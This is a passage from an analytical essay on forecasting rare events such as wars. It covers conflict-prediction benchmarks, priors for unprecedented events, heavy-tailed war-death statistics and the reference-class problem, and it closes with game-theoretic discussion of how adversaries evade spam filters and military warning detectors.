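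Mittermaier and colleagues obtained similarly narrow margins with real data. Their models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a grid cell, then the number of deaths if there are any. They trained one version on the whole area and another on six regions separately, then combined the two in a third. The score for predicting zero everywhere is the average number of deaths per cell per month, so it also measures how violent each year was.

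| Year | CRPS for predicting zero everywhere | Best CRPS from Mittermaier and colleagues | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.924 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.126 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 4% |

The improvement was smallest in the two most violent years, when a few enormous death tolls dominated the average and the models did not come close to predicting them.

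To find out whether such small improvements matter, Mittermaier and colleagues created artificial data with the same proportion of zeros and misplaced a growing share of the forecasts for violent cells. Each additional 10% misplaced worsened the average CRPS by 0.018 in a simulation matched to 2018 and by 0.027 in one matched to 2023. Their models' average lead over the best benchmark was 0.007, a real but modest gain equivalent to placing another three or four violent cell-months correctly out of every 100. The simulation drew its death tolls from past values below 1,000, so we can learn little from it about the largest wars.

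PRIO reported that by February 2025, partway through the forecasting year, the benchmark Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. At the country level, its closest rivals were a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius, which estimates how countries move between states of peace and conflict, and a Bayesian regression by Brandt. At the grid level, the models by Mittermaier and colleagues came next. Mittermaier and colleagues say their models finished first among all contributions at grid level for the full year, but a ranking of contributions does not establish that they also beat the benchmark.

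Conflictology's success shows that a method could do well in the competition without foreseeing any hard onsets. If a country has had no conflict deaths in the past 12 months, all 12 of Conflictology's possible outcomes for that country are zero, so the method gives a new war there a probability of exactly 0%. It was still ahead of methods that tried to anticipate some hard onsets. Two of the entries worked in much the same way. Their summaries describe one as unable to predict any change in trend and the other as unable to predict the outbreak of conflicts.

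### Can the past alone reveal an onset?

Thomas Chadefaux and Thomas Schincariol argued in 2025 for simple autoregressive models, which predict a quantity from its own earlier values. Mittermaier and colleagues cite their work for two parts of this argument. Poverty, weak institutions and other structural causes of war change too slowly to predict when violence will occur. But conflict history changes from month to month, is available in fine detail, and accounts for an outsized share of predictive power. It may also reflect causes that researchers cannot measure but that have already led to violence. If so, extra variables and a more complicated algorithm would add little.

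The argument is strong for countries already at war. Its weakness becomes clear from the simplest autoregressive model:

expected deaths next month = c + φ × deaths this month

With invented values of 0.3 for c and 0.8 for φ, a country with 50 deaths this month gets a forecast of 40.3 for the next, and every country with no deaths gets 0.3. That may be a good average for peaceful countries, and a modeller could turn it into a calibrated probability of war. But a quiet democracy and a state whose army is about to split would get the same forecast, so the model can't help identify which peaceful countries will go to war.

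A longer history helps somewhat, because a model can then distinguish a country that has been at peace for two years from one that has been at peace for fifty. If the model includes deaths in neighbouring countries, it can also warn that a war may spread. Neither addition lets it predict a first war in a calm region.

More elaborate pattern matching has the same limitation. ShapeFinder, which Chadefaux, Schincariol and Hannah Frank entered in the VIEWS challenge, looks for past sequences of deaths that resemble a country's recent sequence and averages what happened next. If a country has had no recent deaths, its record matches a great many past sequences of zeros, nearly all of which were followed by more zeros.

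Models based on past data can be just as slow to adjust when a war ends. The "last month" benchmark had a country-level CRPS of 679 for 2023, compared with 54 for predicting zero. If the average country-month had only 54 deaths, an average error of 679 must come from predicting far too many. Unexpected new wars therefore cannot explain the 2023 result, although Hegre and colleagues attribute the benchmark's poor results in 2021–23 to them. The benchmark used deaths in October 2022 to predict every month of 2023, but a ceasefire in early November 2022 ended most of the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region. It probably predicted that October's very heavy losses there would continue throughout 2023.

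### Better at where than when

Mittermaier and colleagues found that their models predicted the location of violence better than its timing. In cells with continuing conflict, the forecasts matched the general level of violence fairly well but rarely rose and fell with the actual death toll. The researchers note that other forecasting systems have the same weakness. We would expect this from models that rely on slow-changing causes and on records of where people have fought before.

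The models mostly predict new violence near existing violence. They assigned higher risk to a cluster of cells around an active conflict, and violence then occurred in only some of them. In one cell in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast samples for 2018 were zero, but a significant number of people died there.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives another example, from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, while ShapeFinder predicted that many in eight cells. Only seven cells had more than seven deaths. The paper uses this single case to illustrate ShapeFinder's advantages, so it is better evidence of the type of error than of how often each model makes it.

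A forecast that identifies the right region but not the month may be good enough for humanitarian planning, such as when an aid agency decides where to store food for the next year. A minister deciding whether to withdraw diplomats this week also needs the timing, which is the least reliable part of the forecast.

### How average scores hide surprises

A forecaster can get an excellent average score while missing every important event. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a crisis will occur, and it does in only two cases. If she answers 2% every time, her Brier score, the average squared error of her probabilities, is

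(98 × 0.02² + 2 × 0.98²) / 100 ≈ 0.02

Suppose that two of 100 forecasting questions concern crises that do occur, and the events in the other 98 do not. A forecaster who answers 2% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.02, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, about thirteen times as high. The first forecaster knows the base rate, but she has not distinguished the two crises from the other 98 questions, and someone who declares every crisis impossible also scores 0.02. A forecaster who gives the two crises 30% and everything else 2% scores about 0.01. This improves on the constant 2% forecast by only 0.01, even though the warning could be very valuable.

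Prediction intervals have the same problem. When Randahl and colleagues applied a standard method for producing 90% intervals to one of the VIEWS models, the intervals contained 92% of all outcomes, including 98% of the zeros but only 52% of the death tolls above zero. The overall figure is high because most country-months are peaceful. The researchers' own method sets the intervals separately for different ranges of deaths, which restores the coverage of violent months but makes the intervals wider.

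Comparing models country by country does not fully solve the problem. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked one of their models against five benchmarks in each country and averaged the ranks. On the CRPS, it came fifth out of six. In countries with no violence, it came last, because it always gave deaths a small probability while the benchmarks generally predicted none. The scoring therefore penalised it slightly for giving peaceful countries some chance of war.

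The researchers' model had the best average rank when they counted only countries and years in which violence occurred, which they argue are the cases where forecasts matter most. But selecting cases by their outcome ignores false alarms in places that stayed peaceful, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma from the dispute over weather records. Testing only countries with no recent violence, whether or not a war followed, would avoid this and directly measure performance on the hard problem of foreseeing new wars. The results would be noisy, though, because one year would contain few onsets.

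### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was not strictly a hard onset, because government forces had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas since 2014. That history gave grounds for forecasting some deaths in Ukraine, but not a war on the scale that followed. The VIEWS benchmarks for 2022 used data up to October 2021. For Ukraine, Conflictology took its 12 possible outcomes from a year of low-level fighting, so it could not assign any probability to a monthly death toll above that year's highest.

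Every benchmark had poor global scores for 2022. The average toll was about 121 deaths per country-month, five times the 2018 average.

| Benchmark | Country-level CRPS for 2022 |
|---|---|
| World history, the same for every country | 120.3 |
| Zero everywhere | 121.0 |
| Conflictology, from the country's last 12 months | 124.0 |
| Last month's toll continues | 131.0 |

Using a country's recent history made the forecasts worse that year. New or escalating wars cannot fully explain this, because a forecast of zero deaths missed them too. The benchmarks must also have predicted deaths that did not occur. Afghanistan is a likely example, because the Taliban's victory in August 2021 ended a war that had lasted through most of the 12 months of data Conflictology used.

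World history had the best score of the year because it gave every country some probability of a very high death toll. Its forecast was the same for Ukraine as for Portugal, so it could not identify which countries were at greater risk. It also scored less than 1% better than predicting zero deaths.

The American and British governments came much closer than the benchmarks to predicting Russia's attack. They warned publicly of a possible invasion from late 2021. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. The comparison is unequal because the two governments could watch the build-up as it happened and had secret intelligence about Russian plans, while the benchmarks' data ended in October and recorded only deaths.

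Many scholars and some allied governments saw the same build-up but reasoned that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that Putin must be bluffing or planning something smaller. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected this harm to deter Russia. The invasion did harm Russia badly, but these scholars and governments were wrong to infer that Putin expected it to.

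American officials, by contrast, correctly predicted that Putin would invade but badly overestimated how well his army would perform, and some expected Kyiv to fall within days. In March 2022, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

Predicting whether an invasion will happen takes different evidence from predicting how it will go. Troop movements and stolen plans can reveal an intention to attack, but they are much less useful for predicting how hard the defenders will fight or whether the attackers' supplies will reach them. How governments respond to a predicted invasion also depends on how they expect it to go. If they expect a capital to fall within days, they have good reason to evacuate their embassies but little reason to send weapons that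 would take weeks to arrive.

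## What probability should an event without precedent get?

Conflictology, the benchmark that led the VIEWS rankings in early 2025, gives a new war in a country with no recent deaths a probability of exactly 0%. That is too low, because wars sometimes start in peaceful countries, but the right number is hard to determine. A record with no examples of an event is compatible with many probabilities, so an analyst has to add assumptions to arrive at one.

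### Counts of zero

Suppose a state has massed troops on a neighbour's border 20 times without invading, and is now massing them again. If each build-up has probability p of ending in an invasion, the probability that none of the first 20 does is (1 − p)²⁰.

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The 20 quiet build-ups then make low values more credible than high ones. The average of p, weighted by how credible each value has become, is

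∫ p(1 − p)²⁰ dp / ∫ (1 − p)²⁰ dp = 1/22 ≈ 4.5%

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For k invasions in n build-ups, the rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary build-ups to the record, one that ended in an invasion and one that did not.

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values of p near 0% and 100%, in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The British statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that would stay the same if the analyst replaced probabilities with another scale, such as odds. His prior amounts to adding half an imaginary build-up of each kind, so the estimate is (k + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.5/21, which is 2.4%.

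An analyst who does not want to choose a prior can calculate an upper bound on p. The exact 95% bound is the value of p at which 20 quiet build-ups in a row would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives about 14%. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives 3/n, or 15%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The bound is a limit on how high p could plausibly be, so reporting it as a best guess would be a mistake.

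Studying the same 20 build-ups more carefully would not settle which estimate is right. The chance that all 20 would end without an invasion is 98% if p is 0.1%, 62% if it is 2.4% and 39% if it is 4.5%. The record is strong evidence only against high values, such as 20%, which would make that chance about 1%. More build-ups would help, but slowly, because the upper bound would not fall below 1% until 299 had ended without an invasion.

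The choice of prior can therefore determine a decision. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $1 million, and keeping the staff in place costs $30 million if there is an invasion. Evacuation is worth the money, on average, if the chance of invasion is above 3.3%. An analyst who uses Laplace's rule would recommend evacuating and one who uses the Jeffreys prior would recommend staying, although they have the same information and neither has made a mistake.

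All these methods also assume that the new build-up comes from the same process as the previous 20. If a new government has since taken power, the count may be nearly irrelevant.

### Events of an unseen kind

An analyst may also want to know the chance that the next crisis will be of a kind not yet on record. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events on record. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

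Suppose a foreign ministry has logged 50 crises. Twenty were border clashes, 15 were airspace violations and 11 were seizures of fishing boats. The other four were a cut undersea cable, a jammed satellite, a poisoned dissident and a mass expulsion of migrants. Four kinds of crisis occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next crisis will be of a new kind is 4/50, or 8%.

If we remove each of the 50 crises from the log in turn, the other 49 include one of the same kind in all but four cases. So 8% of the crises were new to the rest of the log, and the next crisis should have about an 8% chance of being a new kind if the mix of crises stays the same. New technology would make this estimate too low.

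The estimate also depends on how the ministry sorts its crises. If it groups the cable and satellite crises together as attacks on communications, only two kinds have occurred once, and the estimate falls to 4%. If it describes every crisis in enough detail, each is the only one of its kind, and the estimate rises to 100%. Even a sensible estimate doesn't indicate what the new kind of crisis will be or how much harm it will do.

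### Events larger than the record

Sometimes the kind of event is familiar but its size is not. How much larger than the record the next record-breaker might be depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers the largest values. In a power-law tail,

P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a)

and a lower value of a means a heavier tail. If an event breaks the record, the chance that it is more than ten times as large as the old record is 10^(−a). This is 32% if a is 0.5 and 3% if a is 1.5. The chance that it is more than a hundred times as large is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

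Many familiar quantities, such as height, do not follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes what would happen if the heights of Americans did, with the same average as today. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who met these people in a random order would see a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist.

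In finance, some firms have made the opposite mistake by using a thin-tailed distribution for heavy-tailed losses. In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained large losses at one of the bank's hedge funds by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation measures the typical spread of daily gains and losses. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that if losses followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, a loss of two standard deviations would occur on about one trading day in 44, and a loss of five about once in 14,000 years. A loss of 25 would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

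The losses most likely did not follow that bell curve. Suppose an investor had favoured the normal model by a million to one, and that under the rival model a day like this comes once in 10,000 days. After one such day, the investor should be almost certain that the normal model is wrong.

Dowd and colleagues underestimate how much the tail matters. They acknowledge that real losses have fatter tails than the bell curve, but call this irrelevant because a probability of 10⁻³⁶ is as negligible in practice as one of 10⁻¹³⁶. If losses beyond five standard deviations come once every four years, and the tail beyond that point is a power law with a = 3, then losses beyond 25 standard deviations are 5³ = 125 times rarer and come about once in 500 years.

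A fat tail would not explain several such days in a row. More likely, the fund had estimated its standard deviation from a calmer period. If daily swings had since become ten times as large, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would equal only 2.5 new ones, which even a bell curve produces about once in 161 trading days. That would be a distribution shift, and a better model of the tail, fitted to the calm period, might not have captured it.

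### How large could the next war be?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates tails from the largest observations. One of its central results, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amount w by which an observation exceeds a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, this excess approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

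Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, event size has a maximum. The theorem lets an analyst estimate the tail without modelling all the small events, but she still has to choose the threshold. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary events distort the estimate, and one that is too high leaves few observations.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied this method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Using the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at about 1.5 (*a* ≈ 0.67). Historians disagree about many of the death tolls, so they tested whether the result depended on particular entries by randomly removing up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, 100,000 times. The estimate of ξ stayed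 above 1 in more than 99% of the resulting datasets.

When ξ is above 1, the distribution has an infinite mean. The average death toll in a growing record never settles down, because sooner or later a new war is large enough to dominate all the previous ones. But no war can kill more people than there are in the world, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls with the formula

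Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

where Y is the death toll adjusted for population growth, L is the threshold and H is the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015. The formula hardly changes the tolls of past wars but stretches those near the limit towards infinity. A toll of 73 million, their estimate for the Second World War, becomes about 73.4 million, whereas a toll of 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values, then converted the result back to obtain what they call the shadow mean. With deaths scaled to today's population, the shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths was 36.9 million, about twice the average of those on record.

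Most of such a mean comes from wars deadlier than any that has happened. If the tail is a simple power law with a = 0.67 that stops at 7.2 billion deaths, wars deadlier than the Second World War account for about 80% of the expected deaths. This estimate assumes that the curve fitted to smaller wars also holds for these larger ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that a single power law implies no fundamental statistical difference between catastrophic wars and common ones. FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones is a reason to be wary of that assumption, although the model had to learn how each storm behaves, which is harder than estimating how often storms reach a given size.

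Research on how wars grow offers some support for the assumption. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. A process that repeatedly multiplies the death toll by a random factor can turn an ordinary war into an enormous one, so ordinary and enormous wars may have similar origins. But the largest civil wars tended to de-escalate. The researchers found no such tendency in wars between states, though they had only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 of those wars.

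Clauset had earlier studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which counts only battle deaths. The figures Cirillo and Taleb used often include civilians. He found that the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with a = 0.53, give or take 0.07. (Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53 because he describes the probability density, whose exponent is always higher by 1.) He estimated that any 100-year period has a 43% chance of including a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

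A rough calculation shows how uncertain that figure is. There were 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, or about 28 per century. With a = 0.53, each has a 1.6% chance of reaching the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War, so the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 37%. That chance falls to 23% with a = 0.60 and rises to 55% with a = 0.46. Clauset's own estimate averages over many fitted versions of the model.

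### Has war declined?

These estimates assume that the risk of war is constant over time, while Steven Pinker and others argue that it has fallen since 1945. Clauset tested whether the apparent decline could be due to chance. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, by keeping the dates of all the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. A 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, like the one after 1940, appeared in 62% of these histories. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant.

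Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion. In their data, the average gap between conflicts with at least five million deaths was 93 years, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline.

A failure to detect a decline is also weak evidence that there was none, and tests that use more of the data have found one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also used the Correlates of War data, but modelled the sizes of all the wars, including the smaller ones. They found that the distribution had probably changed, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

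*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, objects to the Correlates of War data itself. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, the data includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes that period look too peaceful and hides any later decline. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and finds that wars began much less often after 1950.

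This is a serious objection to the claim that the risk has not changed, but even a large decline would leave a substantial risk. If wars now start half as often but their sizes are distributed as before, Clauset's 43% chance per century falls only to about 25%.

### Which cases count as precedents?

Every estimate so far depends on a choice of comparison cases. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one the analyst uses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

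In the border example from the first section, 80 of 575 build-ups on all borders (14%) ended in an attack. Suppose the state in question has a record of 20 build-ups and no invasions, but has set up field hospitals this time. Suppose also that three of the six recorded build-ups with field hospitals (50%) ended in an attack. The current build-up belongs to all three classes. Narrower classes contain cases more like the current one, but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only the current build-up, whose outcome nobody knows.

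An analyst can combine classes, but the result depends on how much weight she gives each one. If she counts the 14% as ten imaginary build-ups with 1.4 invasions, and adds the 20 quiet build-ups, she gets 1.4/30, or 4.7%. If she counts it as fifty, she gets 7/70, or 10%. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior are special cases of this method in which the imaginary build-ups do not come from any class.

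Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Some philosophers think it affects only those who define probability as a long-run frequency. Hájek argues that the versions that avoid the problem leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide their actions. For example, a minister has no reason to rely on a degree of belief that can be anything its owner likes.

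The reference class problem is less severe for a system that makes many forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A system that covers every country each month can test whether grouping countries by region or by form of government gives better forecasts, but analysts have no such test for an unprecedented crisis.

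The choice of class also affects estimates of size. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* examined individual violent events within two wars and found density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, equivalent to values of a between 1.5 and 2.5. At those values, an event that breaks the record has at most a 3% chance of being at least ten times as large as the old record. For whole wars between states, with Clauset's a = 0.53, the chance is 30%. An analyst who estimated the tail from individual events and then applied it to wars would greatly underestimate the chance of a war far larger than any before it.

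### Splitting an event into steps

At a workshop that led to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Christopher Barrett, who chaired the planning committee, asked how to look for an event that has never happened. One practical answer is an event tree, which engineers use to study nuclear accidents. It divides the event into steps that have happened before, even if never together.

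Suppose a minister wants to know the chance that a crisis will lead to a kind of naval blockade no one has attempted. The blockading state would have to declare an exclusion zone, board a foreign merchant ship, and fire on a ship that refused to stop. If each step has occurred in 10% of comparable crises, multiplying the three rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

This is correct only if the steps are independent, and they may share a cause. Suppose that in 5% of crises the government has already decided to cut off its neighbour whatever the consequences, and takes each step with 90% probability. In the other 95%, it takes each step with about 5.8% probability. Each step still occurs in 10% of all crises, but the chance that all three occur is 3.7%, almost forty times the first estimate.

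The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a state boards a ship given that it has declared an exclusion zone. In this example, that chance is 44%, and the chance that the state fires after taking the first two steps is 84%. But the record may be too small to estimate these numbers. In 30 past crises, each step would have occurred about three times, and there is a one-in-three chance that no crisis would have included all three steps. An analyst with that record might reasonably treat the blockade as unprecedented, and would have only about three exclusion zones to use in estimating what happens after a state declares one.

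An event tree also covers only the paths someone has thought of. A blockade could begin with mines instead of a declared zone, and leaving out that path makes the total too low. Trees are therefore more useful for showing analysts what to watch for than for producing an exact probability. In this example, the chance of a blockade rises from 3.7% to 37% if the state declares an exclusion zone.

### Are such numbers meaningful?

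Some economists think analysts should not assign these probabilities at all. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Kay and Mervyn King revived this distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), arguing that probabilities for one-off situations give a false impression of knowledge. Foreign policy analysts often defend vague language on similar grounds, according to *Value of Precision* (2017).

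That study also provides some evidence against them. Rounding numerical forecasts to match common verbal categories such as "likely" consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If the exact numbers had been meaningless, rounding them should not have mattered. But this result comes from questions whose answers became known, so it is weaker support for putting numbers on events that may not happen for centuries.

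Refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement either. In the embassy example, a minister who leaves the staff in place acts as if the chance of invasion were below 3.3%. Stating the probability at least lets others question it.

The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb makes a different objection. He uses probability theory to study rare events, as in his work with Cirillo, but rejects the probability of a yes-or-no event as a guide to how much harm to expect. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, criticise forecasting tournaments on these grounds. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematical argument. If P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x, the expected loss from events above a threshold K is

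K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx

with the integral running from K to infinity. The first term is the probability times the loss at the threshold. The second covers the amount by which losses exceed the threshold, and in a heavy tail it can be much larger.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. The first term is 1% of a million, or 10,000 deaths. With a power-law tail, the total is a/(a − 1) times the first term, which is 15,000 if a = 3, 30,000 if a = 1.5 and 110,000 if a = 1.1. If a is 1 or lower, the total is infinite. A forecaster could be exactly right about the 1% and still not know which total is correct.

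The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the research programme behind the "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the programme was never meant to estimate tail risks. Its questions were about events that experts initially gave a 10% to 90% chance, such as the possible fall of the Assad regime in 2013. Tetlock and his colleagues also argue that better forecasts of small events, such as a naval skirmish, can give early warning of larger ones.

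Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that precautions require probabilities too. Taleb and colleagues want to take precautions against systemic risks without waiting for evidence of harm, but concede that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone could identify the frivolous claims without judging how likely the harms are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a new technology. Governments also cannot afford to prepare for every possible catastrophe.

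Taleb and colleagues responded by asking whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In most cases it probably would not. But Tetlock and colleagues had already offered a better test case, in which a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10%. A change that large could justify buying masks and ventilators even if the president did not know how many people would die.

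Taleb is right that a yes-or-no forecast is a poor measure of expected harm, but he and his colleagues also say that forecasts of extreme conflicts are incompatible with probability theory because a is below 1 for wars. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier work with Cirillo, which derived a finite mean from the size of the world population. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo calls the infinite mean only apparent and says extreme value theory can support cautious forecasts of the risk. Expected deaths are therefore defined, though very hard to estimate.

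The evidence on the other side also has a large gap. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may stop improving forecasts as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point. They add that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on the rarest events. Pooling forecasts could shorten the wait. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance per year, about one should occur every ten years, and five in the first decade would be strong evidence that her probabilities were too low. But this would test only the average of her probabilities, and she could still be badly wrong about any one disaster.

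## How do adversaries exploit models of their past behaviour?

An attacker who knows what the defender expects can do something else, and usually moves towards whatever the defender's model handles worst. Natural hazards such as hurricanes do not respond to forecasts in this way. An opponent may switch tactics the week after the defender installs a new system, so the past rate of change is a poor guide to the future.

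### A game with two routes

Suppose attackers can cross a border by route A or route B, and the defender's only patrol can watch one route each night. In the past, 95% of crossings used route A. The defender matches this record by sending the patrol to A on 95% of nights and to B on the other 5%, choosing the nights at random. An attacker succeeds unless they meet the patrol.

| Share of nights on each route | Attacker's success rate on A | Attacker's success rate on B | Share of attackers caught if they keep to old habits |
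|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on A, 5% on B | 5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 50% on each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Following the record works very well until an attacker learns what the defender is doing and takes route B, where he succeeds 95% of the time. In general, if the patrol spends a share q of its nights on route A, an attacker succeeds with probability 1 − q on A and q on B. An informed attacker picks the route with the better odds, so the patrol limits him most by splitting its nights evenly, which holds his chance of success to 50%.

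The even split catches only half of the attackers who never change their habits. The split based on history catches more people overall unless at least 47% of attackers switch to B. It may be the better choice against hundreds of smugglers who rarely share information, but a single hostile army that studies the border is more likely to find the gap.

The game assumes that the attacker knows how often the patrol watches each route but not where it is tonight, that the patrol never misses anyone, and that both routes are equally good. If B were a mountain pass where half of all unwatched attempts failed, the defender would do best to watch A on two thirds of nights, and the attacker would get through one time in three. History is still useful here because it may show that B is difficult.

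The patrol also has to be unpredictable. If it alternated between the routes, it would split its time evenly, but an attacker who noticed the pattern would always succeed. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that most of the security games they reviewed have a single equilibrium, in which the defender randomises and neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They study attackers whose aims are not simply the opposite of the defender's, which is closer to most real conflicts.

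### Spammers and filters

Formal study of this problem began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that existing methods for handling concept shift allowed for data changing over time, but not in response to the classifier. They described filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains if the message gets past the filter.

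They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter, which added up the evidence from each word, missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which calculated how likely each message was to be disguised spam, missed only 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

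The second filter did well because its designers had unusually good information. Each side knew the other's costs, and the designers knew exactly how the spammer would choose his words. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. But they also give efficient methods for learning enough about some simple classifiers to evade them, so keeping a classifier secret offers limited protection.

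Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing, but the game never reached an equilibrium. After the spammer used certain innocent words to disguise spam, the retrained filter associated those words with spam, so he dropped them. Because they no longer appeared in spam, the filter treated them as innocent again after the next round of training. Retraining would cause a similar cycle on the border. After a season of crossings by route B, the patrol would move there, and the attackers would go back to route A.

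### Four ways to defeat a detector

A defender might use a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike its training data, to notice when something has changed rather than predict what an opponent will do next. The opponent can respond by acting in a new way, imitating routine behaviour, gradually shifting what the defender treats as normal, or feeding the defender false data. Of these, the detector can catch only new behaviour with any reliability.

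A hypothetical detector flags a border garrison whenever its troop count is more than 30% above its average for the previous 12 months. If that average is 10,000 and the opponent sends 30,000 troops, the detector flags them at once. But it would miss an attack from the sea, because it counts only soldiers at the border.

Suppose the opponent holds an exercise with 12,000 troops every autumn, and this year uses it to begin an invasion. The detector raises no alarm, and a better detector using the same data would not help. Any detector raises an alarm for some set of inputs. If preparations for an attack produce those inputs exactly as often as ordinary exercises do, the detector flags the same share of both. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch 1% of attacks. Real imitations are imperfect, and the attacker has to keep his force small enough to pass for an exercise.

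This tactic worked for Egypt in October 1973. Days before the surprise attack, an Israeli lieutenant, Binyamin Siman-Tov, told his superiors that Egyptian exercises along the Suez Canal were a disguise for an assault (Jones and Pinfold, 2025, *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*).

An adversary can gradually change what the defender treats as normal. If the garrison grows by 4% a month, it is never more than about 28% above its average for the previous year, so it never triggers the alarm. After two years it has almost 26,000 troops. A detector that always compared it with the original 10,000 would raise an alarm in the seventh month, but it would also raise one, and keep raising it every month, for a garrison that had grown for harmless reasons.

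An opponent can feed the defender false data by moving the troops to another border and leaving dummy vehicles and normal radio traffic behind. The detector relies only on the count, which stays at 10,000. The opponent can also corrupt the defender's training records for future models, or stage so many harmless surprises that the operators raise the alarm threshold. A separate source that is harder to fake might expose the deception, but only if somebody compares it with the first.

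### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

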